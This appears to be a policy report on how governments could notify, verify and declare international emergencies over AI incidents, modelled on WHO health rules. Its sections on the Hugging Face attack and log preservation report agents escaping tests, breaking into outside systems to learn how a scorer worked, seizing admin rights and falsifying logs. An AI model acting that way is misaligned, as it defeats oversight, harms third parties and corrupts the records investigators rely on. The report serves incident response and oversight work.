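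Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that the details of the channel were still to be settled in the coming days. In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent afterwards emphasised an understanding that a human should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even that understanding did not appear in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue.

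A week after the summit, the United States and China had agreed to set up the channel but had not yet done so. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before they can use it, both governments must require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the United States, a developer might report an incident to state officials in California or New York, but nothing obliges those officials to tell the Treasury.

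The experts VOA interviewed disagreed on the threshold. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Only Triolo's threshold would have covered an agent like the one in the Medicare portal, had the portal been Chinese. Chan's is probably closer to what the two governments would accept at first, but the channel would rarely be used.

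A hotline between governments is unreliable in a crisis if nobody has used it before, because the people at each end have never dealt with one another. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The United States and the Soviet Union developed such a habit after 1987 through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchanged routine notices about missile tests and arms inspections. Reporting small incidents could build the same habit for AI. If each government reported every escape of an AI agent into the other's networks, however minor, the duty officers would know each other before a serious one occurred.

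Officially, China would prefer a wider arrangement. Two days after the channel was announced, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. A bilateral channel fits Trump's position, but it would not have helped Australia, which is not a party to it.

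### Reporting frameworks and a proposed registry

The Group of Seven (G7), whose members are large, wealthy democracies, and the OECD have done the most multilateral work on reporting. In 2023, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that asks developers of advanced AI to share information about incidents with each other and with governments. Since 2025, the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the code. Readers can learn from the answers whether a company has a procedure for incidents, but not whether a specific incident, such as an agent escaping, has just happened.

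The OECD's separate framework for individual incidents is closer to what a notification system needs. It has 29 items for the reporter to fill in, only a few of them compulsory. A receiving body could adopt its vocabulary and avoid long arguments over definitions. However, the OECD designed the framework to make records comparable, and nobody has to send the OECD a report by any deadline.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. Their open letter, reported by CNA, also asks that developers keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, consider voluntary commitments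 inadequate.

A registry could reveal patterns across several developers, which no company can see from its own logs. But a registry records past incidents, and the port in Chile needs to be warned by telephone while an incident is happening. The same body could do both, as the WHO does, but it would need staff on duty at night and contacts in every member state as well as a database.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. His argument fits Anthropic's break-ins well, since they began with a misunderstanding about an internet connection, an ordinary, fixable mistake. It fits OpenAI's agents less well, because they got out repeatedly and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Better barriers would have stopped them,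 but the lack of such barriers does not explain why they kept trying.

LeCun's argument is a weak objection to notification, even if he is entirely right. Chernobyl was also an engineering failure, caused by a badly designed reactor and a badly run test, and the people downwind still needed to know. Aviation authorities collect reports of engineering failures so that other airlines can avoid them. LeCun's argument is stronger against the letter's other demands, because a company that has only misconfigured a test may need a better checklist rather than an international inspector.

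The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. That may be true inside the EU. The Act gives the Commission a way to hear about serious incidents, but does not require it to warn those at risk outside the EU, such as a port in Chile.

### What the first message should contain

Governments could agree on a standard warning form long before they agree on a treaty, and response teams could start using it immediately. The form has to be short enough for a tired engineer to complete in 15 minutes. It seems to need at least six items, and the table shows them filled in for the Canadian agent.

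| Item | First message | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| System | An agent running on an unreleased model, with the developer's name | How the model works, what it can do and the instructions it had |
| Time | Began about 06:00 UTC on Tuesday; developer noticed at 11:30 UTC | The full sequence of events |
| Affected parties | One port in Chile; possibly others in the same shipping network | The extent of the damage and any data taken |
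| Containment | Test stopped; the developer has not ruled out copies elsewhere | How the agent got out |
| Confidence | Break-in confirmed; link to the stopped cranes probable | The evidence |
| Contact | A named engineer and a duty officer, with numbers that work at night | Nothing |

The notification should include a time zone with the time of the incident. The Medicare break-in has one date in America and another in Australia, and in a faster incident this mismatch could lead investigators to check the wrong day's logs. The containment line should allow "unknown", and recipients should treat that answer as "not contained". A separate confidence rating for each claim lets the sender include a suspicion without having to defend it later.

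The contact is the item governments are most likely to get wrong, as in the Medicare case, where an email went unread. Every focal point should publish an address and phone number for AI incidents, and somebody should test them every few months by sending a message and timing the reply.

Some details should stay out of the first message even if the sender has them. If an agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a description of the flaw sent to 190 governments would reach some that would like to exploit it. The software's maker should hear about it first and have time to fix it. Response teams already label messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes that runs from red, for the named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. An AI notice could use the same labels. The port would get the addresses and account names the agent had used, so that its engineers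 could search for them, and other governments would get only the six items.

The developer's trade secrets can also wait, and most can stay secret permanently. A foreign government can usually disconnect a server without knowing how a company trained its model. But the right to withhold needs a limit, or senders may never share what they postponed. The sender could have three days to describe the cause and a month to send a full account, with written reasons for anything still missing. The EU's cybersecurity rules follow roughly this schedule.

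On 11 August, the day it reportedly discovered the Medicare breach, OpenAI could probably have completed most of such a form. It knew whose agent was responsible, which portal the agent had entered and roughly when, and that the test was over. It could have included what it learned over the following month of checking in the second message.

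## Checking a report, and finding incidents that nobody reported

Governments need a way to check whether an AI incident notice is true. They also need a way to find incidents that nobody has reported, because in several of the 2026 cases neither the developer nor the victim noticed anything for months.

### How the WHO follows up a rumour

Articles 9 to 11 of the International Health Regulations let the WHO act on information that doesn't come from a government. Its staff scan news sites, social media and doctors' mailing lists. When they find something serious, they must tell the state where the outbreak is reportedly happening and ask for verification. The state has 24 hours to send a first reply, or at least an acknowledgement, with whatever information it has. The WHO can keep its source's name secret if there is a good reason.

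The WHO then offers to help assess the event, which can include sending experts, but it can't enter a country without permission. If the state refuses and the risk is large enough, the WHO can tell other governments what it knows. The wording on this changed from "may" in the 2005 text to "should" in the 2024 text reproduced by the European Commission.

The confidentiality that protects an official notification doesn't cover what the WHO finds in the press, so a government gains a little by reporting first.

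The WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked, and WHO staff saw the news the next day. On 1 January the WHO asked China to verify it. China replied on 3 January, about a day late, and reported 44 cases. The WHO informed other governments on 5 January.

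Other governments had a warning within a week of the leak, but the procedure was much worse at establishing how dangerous the disease was. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but the sequence was not public until a research team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. On 14 January the WHO was still repeating a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. China confirmed on 20 January that it did, the day a WHO team first reached Wuhan. The WHO's power to share information after a refusal was little help, because China had answered, though with too little information.

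### Asking about an AI rumour

A receiving body for AI could watch security companies' blogs, researchers' posts and victims' announcements in the same way. The WHO usually knows which government to ask about a rumoured disease outbreak because the rumour includes a place, but a rumour about an AI incident may not identify the model. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an unidentified agent had attacked it, the receiving body would have had to ask every government with a frontier developer in its territory. With a 24-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to search its records by 17 July.

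A company can deny involvement after a careless search, or after an honest one that missed something, as Anthropic's did in July. Its reply should list the logs it searched, the dates covered and the method used. The receiving body should treat a reply without these details as no reply, which would help with the problem the WHO had in January 2020.

A rival company or a hostile government could also plant a rumour to make a developer open its records. The WHO assesses rumours before it asks about them, and an AI body would have to do the same.

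### Who holds which evidence

| Holder | What its records can show | What they usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which model acted, its instructions, its written reasoning and its commands | The damage elsewhere, or anything a stolen copy does |
| Cloud provider | Which customer's machines sent traffic, where and when | What encrypted traffic contained, or whether a person or a model sent it |
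| Victim | What the intruder did and what it took | Whose model it was and what it was trying to do |
| Outside evaluator | What a model did in tests the evaluator ran | What the same model did anywhere else |
| Intelligence service | Who is behind a server or a campaign abroad | Proof that it can publish without exposing its sources |

A victim may detect an intrusion without knowing that an AI system carried it out, because people and AI agents leave much the same traces. Both use stolen passwords, run the same commands and connect through rented servers. Great speed suggests a machine, but it may only be an automated script of the kind criminals have used for decades. Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. It reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its logs and recognised that the attacker was an autonomous agent, but it couldn't tell whose agent it was. The number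 of agents was also unclear. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the later figure of about 700 with an earlier belief that there had been one or two.

Sometimes an outside evaluator holds the best evidence. OpenAI has described a test run by the contractor Irregular in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular's investigation established that the model had also found and used credentials to operate the site. The site's owner could have seen only a break-in. Someone had to read the test records to learn that the model apparently mistook the site for part of the exercise.

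To show that a model caused harm, investigators usually have to match the developer's records with the victim's. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of harm for which even that isn't enough. When a person becomes ill after months of talking to a chatbot, nobody can tell from one conversation whether they would have become ill without it. Only a comparison across many users might answer that.

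### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the attack from inside OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI gave them two days on site at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment, although OpenAI covered about $400,000 worth of computing.

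They had two main sources. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board that the agents had improvised inside a software store at OpenAI. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

They used these to establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale. They also corrected the usual account of the motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the test's scoring program would check how they had got them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

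The team checked its own evidence where it could. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

It had to take a good deal on trust:

- OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted. The team saw no sign of redaction but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself.
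- The main model was unavailable. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so the team could not test how it behaved in other situations.
- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI itself dates the start of the behaviour to May, and the agents went on to break into more of the company's own systems after 13 July.
- The extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs were all outside the agreed scope.

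There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and one played down plain deception. Wijk and colleagues write that they can't rule out that the model misled them.

The researchers did valuable work, but OpenAI decided what they were allowed to ask. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgements about editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation has this problem. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asks for the kind of access that American air crash investigators have, by law if necessary. That seems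 right for the worst incidents.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. It had proposed a more ambitious approach, in which outsiders would lead or review investigations of the worst ones and have the right to run the models and study their training data.

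### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigation begins after somebody notices an incident, and an evaluator who already works inside the company might notice one that staff have missed or kept quiet about. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

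In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it with "employee-like access". By late November, Anthropic had started embedding them, and OpenAI had offered narrower access than Altman had promised.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group,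 and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour of AI models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access.

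Critics focused on contact with employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The company replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to a footnote in the announcement quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look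 independent at all* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but fairly concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's terms would also work badly for notification. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce's announcement mentions no right to report them to a government.

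A notification law could require evaluators to report a listed incident to the national authority if the company doesn't. They could still wait to publish their findings. In principles issued in September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a public report, but it doesn't justify delaying a confidential notice.

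There may be many incidents that nobody reported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general claimed the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The claim is untested, and the state may be counting minor events. But a court, unlike an embedded evaluator, can order a company to hand over documents.

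### Preserving the logs

Investigators who start work weeks after an incident can read only the records that the company kept. When staff first suspect an incident, they should stop routine deletion and copy the relevant records to a place that the agents can't reach. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out.

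In about 7% of the transcripts the team examined, an agent had also made the log show one command while the computer ran another. These cases were all small tests. A more skilful agent could make a developer's log unreliable in the incidents where it matters most, so investigators need a second record that the agent can't alter, such as the cloud provider's record of network traffic.

The company can also compute a *hash* of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the national authority on the first day. The hash reveals nothing about the file's contents. The authority can later use it to confirm that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the file was accurate to begin with.

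Logs also need exact times. Without reliable times, it is hard to match an agent's command with an entry in a victim's log. The transcripts from OpenAI did not record when each action happened, so the team had to estimate the times, and it checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI recovered.

The company should preserve the model so that an investigator can run it on an isolated machine. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping routine logs. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, and a company that deleted its records after six months might have had nothing left to search.

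### Suspected, probable, confirmed

Health officials don't wait for certainty before they count a case. They class it as suspected, probable or confirmed, and move it up or down as results arrive. AI investigators could use the same words:

- *Suspected*: there are signs of it, but nobody has checked the records that would settle the matter.
- *Probable*: the organisation that holds those records has checked them and believes it.
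- *Confirmed*: somebody independent has checked them too and found no serious alternative.

Each claim would keep its own grade, as in the first message to other governments. For the Hugging Face attack, the grades might have changed like this:

| Claim | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face | Probable | Probable | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's agents did it | No evidence | Probable | Confirmed |
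| Hundreds of agents took part | No evidence | No evidence | Confirmed |
| They wanted the answers to the test | No evidence | Suspected | Mostly wrong: they wanted to know how the scoring worked (probable) |

A suspected incident is enough for a notification, but declaring an emergency would require more than suspicion. If governments insisted on confirmation before warning anyone, the warning about Hugging Face would have come six weeks after the attack.

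The first finding will often be wrong in places, so it should be provisional and include a date for its next revision. Each revision should state what has changed and why. Wijk and colleagues revised their first finding twice. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and received a much fuller set only on the third visit. Until then they had mistaken "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of the agents' project.

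### Trade secrets, weights and state secrets

Companies and governments can object that verification would expose what they most need to protect. A developer's logs may reveal how it trains its models, and access to model weights could let someone steal them. If an army uses the model, the logs may also contain military secrets.

The objection is weakest for weights, because an investigator needs to run a model or read its records but does not need to take a copy away. Working on the developer's premises and machines addresses most of that risk. METR and Redwood worked on site at OpenAI, and Transluce will too. The drawback is that the company controls the equipment, so an investigator should at least be able to bring analysis software and keep sealed copies of the evidence on site.

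Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention use a procedure called managed access, which lets a factory cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before they enter. In an AI investigation, inspectors need to examine the computers. An agent's written reasoning can be the best evidence of what it was trying to do, but it can also contain clues to how the company trained it. OpenAI handled this by letting the team read the reasoning in full but publish only 30 direct excerpts. The team paraphrased others and stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions, so readers lost some detail but know roughly what was left out.

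Foreign governments could receive a summary of the same kind, with a confidence grade for each claim and a list of what the investigators couldn't check. Anthropic makes a similar argument for using outside evaluators, who can see material the company can't publish and report their conclusions. But a summary's reliability depends on its author's independence, and a government that has suffered an attack may not trust one written by people the developer chose.

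Inspections that involve state secrets usually rely on inspectors with a security clearance. The developer's home state would have to clear them, and in practice it would mostly clear its own citizens. If an American company's AI agent damaged a port in Chile, Chile would depend on American inspectors to say what the company had done. A mixed team would be more convincing. Cleared inspectors could handle the classified records, while a Chilean engineer compared the port's logs with a list of the agent's connections and their times. That list need not reveal anything about the model. The United States and China would probably accept this arrangement for civilian systems long before they accepted it for military ones. Even under the chemical weapons treaty, which lets any member demand a sudden inspection of another, no member has ever demanded one.

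## Who declares an emergency, and on what evidence

After investigators have checked a serious report, someone has to decide whether the event is an international emergency. In health, the WHO Director-General makes that decision, and the International Health Regulations set three conditions. The event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the spread of disease across borders, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

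The regulations don't state how many cases make an event extraordinary, or how likely the spread has to be. The Director-General judges that each time. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) is an unusually clear example, because it goes through the conditions one by one for an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda:

- *Extraordinary.* Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri province, but officials suspected 246 cases and 80 deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, a sign of many infections that nobody had found. No approved vaccine or drug existed for this type of Ebola.
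- *Spread.* Two travellers from Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had fallen ill in Kampala, the Ugandan capital.
- *Coordination.* Governments had to work together to find out how large the outbreak was and to control it.

The gaps in this evidence counted in favour of declaring an emergency. Nobody knew how many people had the disease, and the Director-General concluded that the outbreak was probably much larger than the official count. The statement first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which WHO removed after a further test came back negative. The argument for declaring an emergency still held because it didn't depend on any single patient.

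Since September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency". The amended text in the Council of the EU's *International Health Regulations (2005)* defines this as a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely in several states, overwhelmed their health systems and seriously disrupted their societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require faster and broader international action than an ordinary PHEIC. The 2026 Ebola outbreak did not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

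### How the Director-General decides

The Director-General first forms a preliminary view on whether there is an emergency and discusses it with the affected state. If they agree that there is one, the Emergency Committee mainly advises on what governments should do. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The Director-General makes the final decision in both cases.

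The committee met before each of the first eight declarations, but after the ninth. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus on 15 May 2026, and the Director-General declared the emergency on 17 May. (WHO Regional Office for Africa (2026) gives the date as 16 May.) The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

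Consulting a committee need not cause much delay. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* notes that the first one met by teleconference in April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. Longer delays have occurred when Directors-General waited to call a meeting, or when committees met and advised against a declaration.

| Emergency | In force | Time before the declaration |
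|---|---|---|
| Swine flu (H1N1) | 25 April 2009 – 10 August 2010 | About a month after the first cases |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 – | Transmission had risen since late 2013 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 – 29 March 2016 | 138 days after WHO published notice of the outbreak |
| Zika and related neurological disorders | 1 February 2016 – 18 November 2016 | Two months after a regional alert |
| Ebola, Kivu (DR Congo) | 17 July 2019 – 26 June 2020 | More than 11 months after the outbreak began |
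| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 – 5 May 2023 | 30 days after WHO staff saw the first reports |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 – 11 May 2023 | 30 days after the committee first met |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 – 5 September 2025 | One day after Africa's own health agency declared an emergency |
| Ebola, Ituri (DR Congo) and Uganda | 17 May 2026 – | Two days after laboratory confirmation |

The West African Ebola epidemic is the best-known failure to act promptly. WHO published notice of the outbreak on 23 March 2014, but the Emergency Committee did not meet until 6 August, when four countries had already reported cases. The committee immediately found that the outbreak met all three conditions. It could hardly have done so in March, but the disease had crossed borders well before August, and nobody had asked for the committee's opinion.

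The two days in 2026 look far better, though the virus had spread undetected before the laboratory identified it. A fast declaration can't make up for slow detection, which was also the main problem in most of the AI incidents of 2026.

### How consistently committees apply the conditions

In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) read all 66 statements that committees had issued on nine events, six of which were declared emergencies. For each one, they noted which of the three conditions the committee mentioned and how it explained its advice.

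They found that committees had applied the conditions very unevenly. The Zika committee recommended a declaration but mentioned none of the three conditions in its first statement. The yellow fever committee of 2016 acknowledged a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but still advised against a declaration. Committees called swine flu and Zika extraordinary partly because of gaps in knowledge about the virus, yet the committees on MERS and COVID-19, both caused by new viruses, never used the word. The MERS committee met ten times, and no emergency was declared.

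The committee's handling of the Kivu outbreak is the hardest to explain. In June 2019, it called the outbreak extraordinary, accepted that cases in Uganda counted as international spread and asked foreign governments for more money, but concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three conditions. A month later, after a case in Goma, a city of two million, it reversed that conclusion.

Part of the explanation seems to be committee members' worry that a declaration would lead other governments to close their borders, which would make the outbreak harder to fight. Mullen and colleagues argue that the regulations give the committee no authority to consider such political effects, and that WHO should deal with unjustified border closures separately. They also want each committee to state its finding on each condition and to include a lawyer. The worry is reasonable, but it should come from the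 Director-General, who has to answer for the whole decision. When a committee mixes it into its medical findings, others can't tell whether the members doubted the evidence or disliked the consequences.

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) extended this work to 101 statements. It found the same inconsistency, though explanations had improved in recent years. The average statement grew from about 1,000 words before COVID-19 to about 3,000 afterwards. The mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three conditions fully. Both studies examined only published statements, so committees may have reasoned better in private than in print.

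Clearer reasoning did not produce agreement. In July 2022, six members of the mpox committee favoured a declaration and nine opposed it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee. The regulations allow this, whereas a majority requirement would have blocked the declaration.

### All or nothing, or a scale

The COVID-19 committee first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. It had 15 members (Jee, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, 2020). Its chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that half of them wanted a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) declared (Down To Earth, *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'*, 2020). Several others thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of a PHEIC (WHO,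 *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2020). The Director-General waited another week before declaring one.

The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. At its second meeting, when it recommended declaring an emergency, it asked for a way to create that level without renegotiating the regulations (WHO, 2020). Governments later renegotiated the regulations, but they rejected a proposed "early action alert" below the PHEIC and instead added a "pandemic emergency" above it.

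An intermediate level would have given the members who hesitated in January 2020 an option they could agree to. They had good reason to think the outbreak was serious and were unsure only whether it justified the strongest measure available. But a divided committee might also have settled for the intermediate level on 23 January and felt less pressure to meet again a week later.

Scales have other problems. WHO's old scale of six pandemic phases measured how far a disease had spread, not how severe it was, so swine flu reached the top phase in June 2009 although most patients recovered easily. People also stop noticing a warning that is always elevated. The US government never used the lowest two of the five levels in its colour-coded terrorism warning, which it scrapped in 2011.

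WHO already combines a yes-or-no emergency declaration with a scale of risk. In May 2026 it rated the Ebola risk "very high" for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, "high" for Uganda and neighbouring countries, and "low" everywhere else, and gave each group different advice. This way, it doesn't tell a low-risk country such as Portugal to prepare as much as Uganda.

The case for a lower level is stronger for AI than for health because the first useful measures are quick and don't require closing borders. A developer can search its logs for an attacker's address in an afternoon. The "alert" that Gomez and colleagues proposed could be this lower level, and a duty officer at the receiving body could issue one without a committee. To keep alerts from staying in force indefinitely, each should include a request for a specific action by a specific time, such as a log search within 24 hours, and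 lapse once the recipients have replied.

### Draft conditions for an AI emergency

The three health conditions carry over to AI, but a literal translation would make nearly every serious incident an emergency.

An event should count as *extraordinary* if an AI system is out of its developer's control or is causing severe harm, and ordinary remedies have failed or clearly can't work. Those remedies include shutting the system down, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing the flaw it used. Novelty alone shouldn't be enough, as it almost was for swine flu and Zika. Frontier AI is so new that most serious incidents are the first of their kind, and nobody fully understands why a model does what it does.

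*Risk to other states through spread* means that the system, a copy of it or the harm could reach a second state within days by an identifiable route. Having users abroad is not enough, because a popular model already has users in most countries and every incident involving one would qualify. The route could be a stolen copy of the weights, a flaw in software that uses the model, or a corrupted financial dataset on which foreign markets rely. The spread need not have happened yet. Mullen and colleagues found that health committees were confused on this point, and argued that waiting for an infection to cross a border defeats the purpose of the regulations.

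An incident meets the criterion of *need for a coordinated response* when at least two governments may have to act because no single one can stop the danger in time. Help already under way shouldn't count against a declaration. In 2018, a committee decided that an Ebola outbreak in Congo was not an emergency partly because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive". If the same reasoning were applied to AI, a dangerous incident could go undeclared until the engineers containing it began to fail.

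These conditions do not cover slow harms. If chatbots gradually made millions of teenagers in forty countries more anxious, there would be no moment of lost control, and no government could show that the harm had spread within days. Leaving such cases out seems acceptable, because an emergency procedure is poorly suited to a problem that needs years of research and legislation.

An assessor should record a finding on each condition and grade the evidence for it as suspected, probable or confirmed. "Probable" should be enough to declare an emergency, since independent confirmation can take weeks. In the Ebola decision of May 2026, eight confirmed cases supported a conclusion about hundreds of suspected ones. An AI declaration could similarly rest on a few well-checked facts.

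### Choosing the decider

No international body can declare an AI emergency, so governments would have to choose who should.

One official can decide within hours, as in May 2026, and can overrule a divided committee, as in July 2022. The public also knows whom to blame. But an official depends on governments for funding and reappointment. A declaration would most likely concern the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, and those are the governments an official would find hardest to offend.

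An expert committee is harder to pressure and knows more than any one person. However, its members answer to nobody, and the health committees have shown that experts easily drift into guessing at political effects. A committee with the final say would not have declared an mpox emergency in 2022.

**A council of states** would have the most authority, because governments are more likely to follow decisions they made themselves, but it would be slow. The UN Security Council adopted its first resolution on COVID-19 on 1 July 2020, five months after the WHO declared an emergency. The United States and China had been disputing whether the text should mention the WHO. On AI, either country could veto a declaration about its own companies.

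**An automatic rule** would prevent lobbying and delay. For instance, a treaty might provide that an emergency begins if a developer has not confirmed control of an escaped model within 12 hours. But somebody would still have to decide whether the facts fit the rule, and a company would know how to word its report to avoid triggering it. A rule written for the models of 2026 also might not fit later ones. Even in health, where one case of smallpox automatically triggers notification, no disease automatically triggers an emergency declaration.

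The best arrangement probably combines the first two, with a limited use of the fourth. The head of the receiving body would decide within 24 hours of a report that might qualify. An expert committee would advise and publish its finding on each condition, but the head could act first and consult it afterwards, as the Director-General did in 2026. If the head did not decide in time, an alert would start automatically. Governments could check the head's power by letting a two-thirds majority overturn a declaration, which is safer than letting one powerful state prevent it.

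Regions can declare an emergency without waiting for a global decision. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of continental security". *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents this power as a way for African governments to rely less on a distant committee. Africa CDC used it for mpox on 13 August 2024, and WHO declared its own emergency the next day. The European Union could do something similar for AI, since it already receives reports from developers. A European declaration would not be binding in California, but it would make a global official's silence more awkward.

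### Experts with ties to the companies

A committee assessing a runaway AI agent needs people who understand how frontier models behave. Many of these people work for frontier developers, and others once did and still own shares in them. University researchers often depend on the same companies for computing time, access to models or grants, and their best students leave for jobs there.

WHO had a milder version of this problem with swine flu. It kept the names of the first Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from lobbying. In 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier advice on pandemics had also done paid work for makers of flu drugs and vaccines. The secrecy made suspicion worse, because nobody outside WHO could check whether committee members had similar ties. WHO now publishes members' names, and committee statements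 have regularly covered declarations of interest since COVID-19.

Disclosure may be enough when only a few members have ties, but it won't help much if 12 of 15 have a financial interest in the company under discussion. Conflicts can also bias members in opposite directions. An employee of the company that lost control has a reason to play the incident down, while an employee of its rival might gain if governments told customers to stop using the product. A researcher who has spent years warning of disaster may be too quick to conclude that one is happening.

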